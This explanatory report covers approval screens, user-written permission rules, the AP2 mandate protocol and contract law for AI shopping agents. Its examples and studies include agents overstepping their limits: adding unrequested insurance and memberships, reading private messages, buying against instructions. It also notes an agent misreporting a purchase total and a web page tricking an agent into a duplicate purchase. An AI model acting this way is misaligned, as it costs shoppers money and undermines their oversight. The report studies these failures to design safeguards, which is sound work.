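Having the final say on a purchase does little for shoppers if the approval screen leaves out whatever they would have objected to. Designers have tried to help shoppers catch problems more often by drawing attention to the screen, making them think before they answer, making checks quicker, and changing the information shown.

### Warnings that change their appearance

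A screen that looks different each time should hold people's attention for longer. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues tested this in a brain scanner over five days. Half of their security warnings stayed the same, while the rest varied, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Attention fell much less for the varied warnings than for the fixed ones, and this difference lasted all week.

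In the app-store experiment from the same research group, varying the warnings slowed the decline in refusals but did not stop it. Variation can also irritate people. One of the researchers says in BYU's *Study of Android users* (2018) that warnings should vary enough to get attention without annoying anyone. *Rotating online behavior change interventions increases effectiveness but also increases attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) found this trade-off in software that helps people spend less time online. Rotating the software's techniques made them work better, but more people stopped using it.

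People recognise a genuine payment screen partly by its familiar layout, so if the real screen changes every week, a fake one will probably be harder to spot. The changes also draw attention to the whole screen, when the shopper may need to notice just one line.

### Touching or typing the important line

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, designed dialog boxes that direct people to a particular line. In one experiment, they paid people to dismiss the same box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line in the box just counted how many they had dismissed. After a while, it changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. These are the shares of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, after roughly 22 boxes:

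| Design of the box | Noticed at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% |
| Important line in yellow on black | 19% |
| Moving highlight, then a short delay before "yes" works | 59% |
| Mouse must sweep across the line before "yes" works | 58% |
| User must retype the line before "yes" works | 73% |

Colour alone did little for people who had seen the box many times. The other three designs worked much better, but they took longer. The first sweep took about 37 seconds because people had to learn the gesture. With practice it took under five seconds, still three or four seconds longer than the ordinary box. Retyping was slower.

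The group then varied the number of repetitions. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, reported that two designs showed no decline as repetitions increased, and both made people interact with the line that changed. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, later repeated part of this study with the same software. The counts from both studies give these shares of people who noticed the change:

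| Study and design | After 1 box | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary box | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Original, sweep | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Rerun, ordinary box | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Rerun, sweep | 55% | 44% | 37% |

In the rerun, the sweep also lost much of its effect, perhaps because people learned to make the gesture without reading. But after 20 boxes, more than twice as many people noticed the change with the sweep as without it.

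Busse and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,236 people, most of whom believed they had money at stake. These participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they opened, up to 50 cents, and lost all of it if they opened one from an unknown sender. The bonus reduced the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points compared with people who had no bonus. The sweep held up better here than in the rerun. Seeing 20 boxes first instead of one raised the share of wrong answers by 16 points with the ordinary box but by only about one point with the sweep.

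The effect of money is encouraging for purchases, because shoppers always have money at stake. But these participants saw their bonus drop to zero as soon as they made a mistake, whereas a shopper may not find out for weeks that they approved the wrong thing.

### An altered name in plain view

An approval screen that shows the payee and the amount protects customers only if they compare both with what they intended. A fraudster who changes one letter of a company's name or one digit of an account number relies on customers not checking these details.

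Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a similar test with software instead of payments. They asked people to try out online games, and 2,277 of them reached a box asking permission to install a program. The box listed the publisher as Microsoft for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of the o's, for others. With an ordinary box, the publisher's name made almost no difference, as 63% installed the program from Microsoft and 61% installed the one from the impostor.

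When people had to retype the name before installing, 60% still installed the genuine program and only 32% installed the fake. Of the 31 people who installed the fake after retyping its name, 23 could later pick that name out of a list, so they had apparently read it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software made it safe. A bank customer might similarly notice an odd payee and assume the bank would have blocked a fraud.

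The participants were paid online workers, so the percentages probably don't apply to banking. An altered amount should be easier to notice than an altered name, because most people know roughly what they meant to pay. Hardly anyone remembers a payee's account number. Software can compare it with the number on the original invoice far more reliably than a person can, and needs to involve the customer only when the two differ.

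### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who see a machine's suggestion before forming their own view tend to start from it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think at the moment of decision. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

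Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after they waited 30 seconds, clicked a button, or made their own choice, which they could then revise. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Across the three delayed designs, people followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who had no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so delaying the suggestion undid only part of the harm caused by the AI's errors.

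Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Over all the questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by about five points on the rest. At those rates, forcing reduces the total number of right answers if the AI is wrong less than about one time in five. It can still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as with an expensive holiday.

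People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its approval screen by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick one that lets more mistakes through.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar step for AI agents in general, in which users record their own view before seeing the agent's. Someone buying a television would have to do much of the shopping themselves to form that view. A grocery shopper has already decided what to buy when they write their list, so the agent only has to keep the list and show it next to the basket.

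### Explanations that are quick to check

In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also got explanations, but people still followed most of the bad suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. In this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, so an explanation that takes as long to check as the original problem doesn't change that balance.

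In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some people saw only its answer. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, or a written list of moves such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route would find the mistake.

A maze of 50 squares by 50 is slow to solve, but a proposed route is quick to check if it is drawn on the maze and much harder to check if it is written as a list of moves. As researchers had predicted, people's reliance on wrong answers depended on how difficult the maze was, how much effort it took to use the explanation, and how much money they could earn by being right.

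Unlike many explanations, the drawn route also looks wrong when the answer is wrong. An agent could write "This laptop has excellent reviews and suits your needs" about almost any laptop, so the sentence wouldn't help a shopper spot a bad choice. "You need an HDMI port; the maker lists only USB-C" gives the shopper a contradiction they can see in a few seconds, and a link to the right line of the maker's specification would let them confirm it.

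### Consequences instead of actions

An action can look harmless even when its result is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only those gives the user no reason to refuse.

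The researchers had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement. Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, and half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
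| Adds the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instructions and showed exactly what the agent was about to send. It also stated in one place that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The screen left the reviewer to judge whether the request was a violation, and the reviewer could open the records behind each statement.

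Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them reduced bad approvals by another eight percentage points, but with only 20 people per screen, the true effect could be from a 20-point fall to a four-point rise. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, rearranging made no difference, and people approved seven of 30 bad requests with each screen.

The fullest screen took 17 seconds longer than the shortest, and people using it approved seven fewer good requests out of 120. With the lamp's figures from the previous section, those losses would outweigh the benefit unless more than about 10% of purchases were wrong. If the drop in good approvals was due to chance, the break-even point would fall to about 2%. The value of a fuller screen therefore depends heavily on whether it makes people more discerning or just more inclined to refuse, and this experiment was too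 small to tell. A shopper would also see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did, and might become less careful.

For a purchase, the technical action is paying a certain sum to a certain company. The consequences include what will arrive and when, what the card will be charged later, whether the shopper can get the money back, and how the order differs from the request. Specific wording probably helps too. According to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Modic and Anderson found that people ignore a general warning that a web page "might harm your computer" but pay attention to one that describes malware stealing their bank details. By the same logic, "$12.99 a month from 5 January" should work better than "recurring charges may apply".

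Someone also has to check that the screen describes the consequences accurately. Hossain and colleagues used separate software that recorded what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own account. In a test, it detected 107 of 120 violations. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people more than a plain prompt would, and they did not test how often reviewers would notice the error.

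### When undoing is better than asking

An agent can buy without asking and let the shopper undo the order, which takes much less time than a prompt when nothing is wrong.

Suppose the shopper buying the lamp gets a notice after each order and can undo it by cancelling free of charge before it ships. Glancing at the notice takes five seconds, or about three cents' worth of time. The shopper notices and cancels half of the wrong orders, compared with the 80% they would catch if the agent asked first, and never cancels a good one. When one lamp in ten is wrong, asking first is better, with an average gain of $1.22 against 97 cents for undo. When one in 50 is wrong, undo still gains 17 cents, while asking first loses about eight cents. With these figures, undo is better whenever fewer than about 6% of purchases are wrong.

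Undoing an order requires the seller to accept the cancellation. An agent can delay an order without the seller's cooperation, for example by holding it for two hours and then sending it unless the shopper objects. A delay suits late-night impulse purchases and routine reorders, because neither is urgent, but works poorly for concert tickets, which may sell out in the meantime.

A notice after purchase with no right to cancel is weaker, but it can limit an ongoing loss. Someone who learns that their order included a membership can end it before the first monthly charge. A notice also helps when the agent has failed to ask for approval. Geoffrey Fowler learned about the $31 eggs from his credit card app, not from Operator.

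Free returns let shoppers examine the goods and find out whether shoes pinch or a lamp suits the room, which no approval screen can show them. Returns still take time, and in the lamp example, the half hour was worth more than the postage.

None of these alternatives protects someone who buys a fare that is non-refundable from the moment of booking. The airline won't reverse the purchase, a notice arrives too late, and there is nothing to send back. A delay before booking lets the shopper object, but only if they see the message in time, because the purchase goes ahead unless they reply. An ordinary prompt requires a reply before anything is bought, so a shopper who is asleep or on a plane ends up with no ticket, which is usually a smaller loss than an expensive ticket for the wrong week.

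### Measuring the catch rate with planted mistakes

A company can measure what share of mistakes people catch on its approval screen by planting some, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues call planted mistakes canaries, and suggest that an employer could give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

To test whether shoppers notice errors, the software might occasionally add an item they never requested, then remove it before payment and tell them about it, whether or not they approved the order. A designer would need to measure separately how often shoppers catch wrong quantities, altered sellers and hidden subscriptions, because a screen that makes one of these obvious may hide another. The designer would also need to count how often shoppers refuse correct orders, because a screen that scared people into refusing would otherwise seem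 excellent.

Planting mistakes in one household's orders can't reliably measure how often the shopper catches them. If one weekly order in ten contains a planted mistake, collecting 20 takes about four years, and if the shopper catches eight, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A company that plants one mistake each for 1,000 customers can measure the average catch rate to within about three percentage points.

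Planting mistakes too often would distort the test results. People find more errors when errors are common, so shoppers who see a planted mistake every few weeks may check more carefully than they would with an agent that errs once in 200 orders. They may also lose trust in the agent, as Bainbridge feared operators would if designers added artificial failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that records of how carefully people check can be used for workplace surveillance. Customers should at least know in advance that they will be tested.

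### One grocery order on two screens

Suppose a shopper asks for 30 grocery items for under $120, including plain yoghurt. The plain yoghurt is out of stock, so the agent picks a sweetened vanilla one. It also accepts a delivery membership, free for a month, that the shop offered at checkout. Here are two ways to ask for approval:

| Part of the screen | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
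| Heading | Confirm your order | You asked for 30 items under $120 |
| Items | 31 items (tap to view) | 29 items match your list (tap to view) |
| Yoghurt | Not shown | Plain yoghurt is out of stock. Choose: vanilla with added sugar, $5.20, or no yoghurt |
| Membership | Counted as item 31 | Not on your list: delivery membership, free until 5 January, then $12.99 a month until you cancel. Choose: add or leave out |
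| Payment | $116.20 | $116.20 today to Corner Grocer, or $111.00 without yoghurt |
| Refunds | Not shown | Cancel free until 6 p.m. on Friday. No returns on fresh food |
| Button | Approve | Order groceries (works after both choices) |

The better heading repeats the shopper's request, as Hossain and colleagues' fuller screens did, so the shopper can compare it with the order instead of relying on memory. Showing the two departures from the request makes the order easier to check, because the shopper reads two lines instead of searching through 31. Explanations were useful in the maze experiments because they also made checking easier.

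The button stays inactive until the shopper has answered both questions, much as the boxes in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' study stayed inactive until people had touched or typed the important line. Neither answer is preselected, because preselected options misled most people working alone in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Separate choices also let the shopper refuse the membership and still buy the groceries. The screen shows the exact charge and date, following Modic and Anderson's finding about specific warnings.

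These questions appear only when the order differs from the list. Most weeks, the shopper would see a short screen, so the longer one should look unfamiliar. If it appeared every Saturday, people would probably learn to tap "vanilla" and "leave out" without reading, as some seem to have learned to sweep the mouse.

The better screen might take 18 seconds longer, which is worth 12 cents at $24 an hour. If people take four or five months to cancel, as Einav and colleagues' estimates suggest, an unwanted membership would cost about $58. The extra time is worth it if it prevents one unwanted membership in nearly 500 orders.

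The weak point is the line "29 items match your list". If the agent had misread "plain" as "vanilla" and checked its own work, it would count the vanilla yoghurt among the 29. Separate software should make the comparison, using the shopper's original words and the shop's record of the basket. Even then, six cartons of milk might pass as a match for "milk". The shopper would have less reason to look for this mistake than on the weak screen, because they would have just read on the better one that the milk is right.

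## Can people set the rules in advance?

A standing permission requires careful attention only when the shopper sets it up, while even a good approval screen requires it every time. One careful decision about limits might therefore replace many careless ones. A household that spends ten minutes in January deciding what its agent may buy would also save time, since answering a 30-second prompt every week takes 26 minutes a year. It would make that decision before habituation sets in, and software would then apply it consistently to every purchase.

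Setting rules in advance works only if people write rules specific enough to decide whether a purchase is allowed, and if those rules separate the purchases they want from the ones they don't.

### One day under three kinds of permission

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested whether rules people write themselves protect them better than approving each action does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the results for 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day. The agent sorted out an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening.

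Eleven of the agent's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its tasks. In the other seven, the agent overreached by trying to add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 airport lounge pass, phone the airport, delete an old work timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. Yan ran the model before the study, so everyone in this group saw the same ten requests, including all seven overreaching ones.

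Before the day began, the third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each type of action, participants chose whether the agent should act on its own, ask first, or never act. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
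|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

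The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group.

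Few overreaching actions ran automatically under the rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of this group's 245 overreaching actions triggered prompts, and 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Participants approved 133 of the prompted actions, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Participants who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that category, so the rule-writers who did see prompts may already have been more permissive. This can't explain the whole gap in the spending figures, because only four of the 35 rule-writers had chosen something other than "ask" for money. Even if all four would have refused the insurance, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 35% of those asked to approve every action. A gap that size on one item could be chance, but the rule-writers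 had the highest approval rate on all seven items.

The experiment can't show why they approved so much. Perhaps people who have just set a rule feel they have already done the checking. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company that judged its permission settings by that feeling would have missed the difference.

### Why people chose "ask"

Before the simulated day, everyone said what they would want in two examples from each category. For spending, the examples were a small fee needed to finish a task (an airport ride) and an optional extra they hadn't requested (a lounge pass). The rule-writers gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule. That was reasonable because a single rule about spending can't both allow the ride and forbid the pass.

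But the broad categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, participants gave the same answer to both examples, either "do it automatically" or "never", but they made that answer a rule in only half of those cases. With private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They didn't know what would come up that day and may have wanted to be able to decide later.

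"Ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle choice. When the prompt arrives, the person has other things to do, and the agent is proposing something specific that may sound sensible. The people who wrote the rules saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24.

Participants may have had good reasons to change their minds. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant welcomed it. Someone who likes the $12 insurance and approves it has arguably lost nothing, so a low blocking rate might just mean that people accepted some useful suggestions. However, outcomes under the rules matched participants' earlier answers no better than outcomes in the group with the model, so the rules didn't bring the agent noticeably closer to what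 people had said they wanted.

### What one simulated day can show

Nobody in the experiment could lose money, which probably made every group more willing to approve a lounge pass. This affects the approval rates more than it affects the differences between groups.

The experiment's short length is a bigger problem for testing the idea of one careful decision. Judging from Yan's figures, participants spent about 31 seconds writing all four rules. People who took ten minutes, or who could revise a rule after a bad week, might do better. Rules would also save more time the longer people used them. Without the 31 seconds of setup, a second day like the first would take the rule-writers about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approve everything.

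Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone because it was too small. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones, but they don't explain the result. Among the 94 participants assigned at random, the rule-writers still blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved every action, although only 16 were rule-writers.

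The four broad categories may be the most important limitation for shopping, because real products offer spending limits instead of a single rule about money. A limit on each purchase wouldn't have helped here, though, because any limit high enough for the $35 ride would also have allowed the $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass.

A total budget of $35 would have worked only if the agent booked the ride first. In one of the two scripted versions of the day, it proposed the insurance before the ride, so the budget would have allowed the insurance and then blocked the ride. A rule that specified the purchase, such as "this ride and nothing else", would have worked in both versions.

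The experiment also provides little evidence about automatic review that can refuse actions, since the model could only allow an action or pass it on to a person. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If the model had refused everything it flagged, no overreaching action would have run, but three necessary actions would also have failed, including the ride to the airport.

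### From a request to a signed mandate

A rule that names the purchase has to be in a format that shops and payment companies can check. Google announced one such format, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for every purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and it goes to the credential provider (a wallet or other service that supplies the payment details), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Both final mandates contain a code calculated from the merchant's signed order, which ties them to that order and to each other.

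The shopping agent drafts the mandates but can't sign them for the person. It has to pass them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on predictable code without a language model. The screen might belong to a phone, a banking app or a separate part of the agent's own app. This addresses one of the problems with Operator, which reported too low a total for Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. With AP2, the shopper reads the mandate itself instead of the agent's summary, and a mandate that doesn't match the merchant's order will fail.

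When the shopper is available to approve a finished basket, the purchase follows these steps, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs an order for it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The shopper reads them and approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token in place of the card number.
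5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The processor and the merchant send signed receipts.

If the shopper wants the agent to buy something later, without them, they approve a set of constraints instead of a basket. The trusted surface signs "open" mandates that contain these constraints and a key that identifies the agent, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates itself. The companies then compare the order with the constraints the shopper approved:

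| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The basket is the one it offered, and the seller, products and quantities meet the constraints |
| Credential provider and any card network involved | The amount, payee, payment method and date meet the constraints |
| Payment processor | The payment belongs to this order |
| Shopper, when approving | The constraints match what they want |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a company to treat any constraint it can't interpret as failed. The merchant or credential provider can then ask the shopper to approve the finished basket. One company may play several or all of these roles, in which case the checks are less independent than they look.

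### "These shoes, under $100, this week"

Suppose a shopper sees a pair of running shoes for $120 and tells their agent to buy "these shoes, under $100, this week". The agent has to turn the request into constraints. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable products with quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds others, including limits on amount, date, repeat purchases and total budget.

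| The shopper's words | A possible constraint | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "These shoes" | One pair, with the product code for blue in size 9 | Would black be acceptable? |
| "Under $100" | A payment of no more than 9,999 cents | Does the limit include tax and delivery? (In AP2, it applies to the whole payment) |
| "This week" | Payment by Sunday 13 December | Do the shoes have to arrive by then? |
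| Nothing about the seller | A list of three well-known shops | Would an unfamiliar shop be acceptable? |

On Thursday, one of the three shops cuts the price to $89, and tax brings the total to $95. The agent obtains a signed order and signs the final mandates. The credential provider confirms that the amount, shop and date meet the constraints, and the shop confirms that the product and quantity do. The sale goes through while the shopper is at work.

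The constraints give real protection. A total of $110 would fail however persuasive the agent found the seller's page. If the agent added a pair of socks, the order would also fail, because AP2 requires the basket to contain the listed products and nothing else. The price limit is in the payment mandate, so the shop doesn't need to see it. This is useful because a shop that knew the shopper would pay $99.99 would have less reason to charge $89. (A shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit after the sale, and remember it.)

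The agent or the developer can still make mistakes when translating the request. AP2 defines the maximum payment in whole cents, but its example gives the figure as 100.50, apparently in dollars. If software read a limit of 9,999 cents as dollars, the shopper's limit would rise from $99.99 to $9,999. In AP2's example of a permission to buy shoes, the product code includes the size but the title doesn't. If a trusted surface showed only titles, the shopper couldn't notice a wrong size.

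The shop could also sell the shoes as a final sale, with no returns. AP2's example order includes the return policy, but the protocol has no built-in constraint for it. Yet people in Shimizu and colleagues' study nearly always wanted the agent to check with them before buying a final-sale item.

A malicious web page could also trick the agent into using one permission to buy two pairs from different shops. AP2 forbids an agent from using the permission again unless the first attempt was rejected. Credential providers may refuse overlapping orders but don't have to, so the shopper partly depends on the agent company's software to enforce the rule.

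### What the signatures prove

After the sale, the mandates and receipts are strong evidence that someone approved these constraints on a trusted surface, that the final order met them, and that the merchant accepted the order. But the agent inferred the constraints from the shopper's words before the shopper approved them, so AP2's documentation overstates the protocol's aim when it describes it as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". If the shopper wanted the trail-running version of a shoe and the agent listed the road version, every signature on the order for the wrong shoes would be valid.

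AP2 requires the agent to repeat its interpretation of the request back to the shopper. This helps only if the shopper reads it and notices any errors in it. That may be harder than checking a finished basket, because the shopper has to imagine all the orders the constraints would allow. *Get In, Decide, Prove* similarly says of payment protocols in general that their signatures don't show whether the signed basket matched the request.

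In one of AP2's two models of trust, the company that provides the agent collects the shopper's approval and signs with its own key, so the signature doesn't come from the shopper's device. The record then proves that the company vouches for the approval.

Keeping the original request would help people investigate mistakes. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop, the agent company and the payment service all have accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. Luitel proposes that the agent company keep the person's original request with the structured limits the person approved, so that investigators can compare the two.

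*Life of a Transaction* describes the earlier version of AP2, in which a mandate included a description of the shopper's goal in ordinary language. Version 0.2 has no dedicated field for this description. The shop therefore receives less private information, but if the agent misreads the request, the mandate may contain only the misreading.

A shop that insisted on AP2 mandates would have stopped the shirt order, because the person had signed nothing that allowed a purchase. Other shops might have accepted it on the strength of access the person had granted weeks earlier. AP2 probably doesn't yet reach many shops. *Get In, Decide, Prove* looked for support for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping system designed to work with AP2, and found it at 28 of 429 business websites. The sample consisted of named clients of two payment processors, so the share among all shops could be different.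 (How much a mandate counts for in a dispute is a question for the law and the card networks.)

### Limits that are easy to state

Price, seller, date and total budget make good rules because any two computers should get the same result when checking an order against them. Computers can't check "comfortable" or "a present my sister would like" this way. Acceptable substitutes are an intermediate case because AP2 can handle them only if the mandate lists every acceptable product.

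Setting the rules in advance is manageable for shoes but awkward for groceries, because an AP2 order fails if any required item is missing. If each of 30 items has a 97% chance of being in stock, and shortages are independent, the whole list will be available only about 40% of the time. Naming one equally available substitute for each item raises the chance to about 97%, but the shopper then has 60 products to check. Most people would rather say "any similar yoghurt", which leaves the agent to decide what counts as similar.

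Developers can add new constraints to AP2 if they define exactly how to evaluate them. A rule such as "at least four stars" would be possible, but a high rating doesn't guarantee quality. The obviously fake bargains in Search Engine Journal's test had perfect ratings, so they would have passed.

Even a price limit can be hard to apply while the agent is comparing shops. *Get In, Decide, Prove* used automated rules to assess 330 merchants with online stores, and could determine the full cost before checkout at only 18. At the others, the most common problem was unclear tax. The true number is probably higher than 18, since an audit found that the rules often missed terms stated on the pages. The assessment was a pilot by a company with its own product to promote. In AP2, the merchant's final order sets the total before payment, so the limit still holds, but the agent may waste time on shops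 that turn out to be too expensive.

A spending limit is useful mainly because it caps the loss even if the shopper never looks at another prompt. The limit has to cover total spending, though, because small purchases add up, as they could under Amazon's old password threshold. An agent allowed to spend $100 a week can spend $5,200 in a year unless a total budget stops it sooner. AP2 has separate limits for each payment and for the total.

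A spending limit can also decide when the agent should ask, with price standing in for the size of the possible loss. Suppose an agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, the shopper catches half of the wrong ones when asked, and a wrong purchase costs half its price to put right. Each prompt then saves an average of half a cent per dollar of the price. If answering takes 20 cents' worth of time, asking is worthwhile above $40. (This ignores the good purchases that the shopper refuses.)

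The same calculation gives different limits for other purchases. If the shopper would lose the whole price, as in some final sales, the limit should be $20. If the agent gets one purchase in ten wrong, as it might with clothes, the limit should be $8. For a routine reorder that goes wrong once in 500 times, it should be $400. A single limit of $40 would therefore make the agent ask too often about dishwasher tablets and too rarely about shirts. Separate limits for different kinds of purchase would fit better, but the shopper would have to write more rules.

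### Learning the rules from past choices

If people won't write detailed rules, software could try to work them out from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this with permission to share personal data. They asked 205 people what an assistant should be allowed to share in a range of scenarios. Their software then predicted each person's decisions from their other answers and those of similar people.

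The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without data on a person's earlier decisions, and rose substantially once the person had answered one to four queries. It reached 94.4% when the software made only its most confident predictions and left the other decisions to the person.

This 85% accuracy isn't directly comparable with Shimizu and colleagues' result for purchases (about 79%, after 30 to 40 answers), because the two studies asked different questions. But other people's answers were much more useful for predicting decisions about data than about purchases, which suggests that people agree more about who should see their data than about when an agent may buy things for them. An accuracy of 85% would also be too low for unsupervised buying, because about one decision in seven would be wrong.

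Another problem with learning from approvals is that the software will also learn from careless ones. In Yan's experiment, rule-writers approved the unrequested insurance in 19 of 31 prompts. Software trained on those answers could predict that most rule-writers want travel insurance, although some may have tapped "allow" without much thought. Neither written rules nor approvals are a reliable guide to what people want, because people write rules before they know the details of a purchase and may approve it without reading them.

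Yan suggests combining the two. When a person has repeatedly approved similar actions, the agent could propose a narrow rule for them to confirm. It might ask, "You've approved this coffee from this shop six times. Should I buy it once a month without asking, for up to $15?" The shopper only has to judge a product they know, and AP2 can express every part of the rule. A broader proposal, such as "buy groceries without asking", would be riskier. According to Yan, tests of an experimental assistant called Janus with simulated users showed that a rule based on one decision may not suit later cases.

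The six approvals are also weak evidence if the shopper didn't read the prompts. The agent could show what the shopper paid each time along with its proposal, so that someone who has been overpaying for coffee might notice before making the order permanent.

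## What counts as consent in law, and who pays for a mistaken purchase?

An agent can follow its owner's rules exactly and still buy something the owner doesn't want. PYMNTS gives the example of a person who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. Without asking again, the agent could choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance, all within the budget.

Suppose a purchasing agent buys a traveller two non-refundable tickets for $2,400 and $180 of insurance. Refundable tickets for $2,850 were also within the budget. Two weeks later the traveller's plans change, but the airline will refund nothing and the insurance doesn't cover a change of plans. The traveller wants the $2,580 back. The airline might owe it if there was no valid contract, and the bank might owe it if the payment was unauthorised. Otherwise the traveller has to rely on whatever protection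 the companies involved have promised.

### Is there a contract with the airline?

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). So the traveller can't escape the contract just because they never saw the fare.

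The drafters reasoned that the necessary human intention comes from programming and using the machine. For example, if a computer orders goods when stock runs low, they treat the order as one made by the computer's owner. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* applies the same reasoning to an agent that negotiates a subscription price, so the deal would bind the consumer as if they had negotiated it themselves.

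But the stock computer follows limits that somebody set, while a shopping agent has to interpret a vague request. The drafters anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day let electronic agents act autonomously, and their comments leave courts to adapt the definition. Section 14 also provides only that a contract "may" be formed, and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law. It doesn't settle whether the agent had authority to buy this fare.

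An article on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, discusses a similar dispute about printer toner. A user tells an agent to reorder the usual toner, which is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The agent stays below its spending limit and follows its rule on substitutes, but the article argues that this doesn't prove the user authorised the purchase. Legal authority also depends on what the user's words reasonably conveyed and how much discretion they gave the agent.

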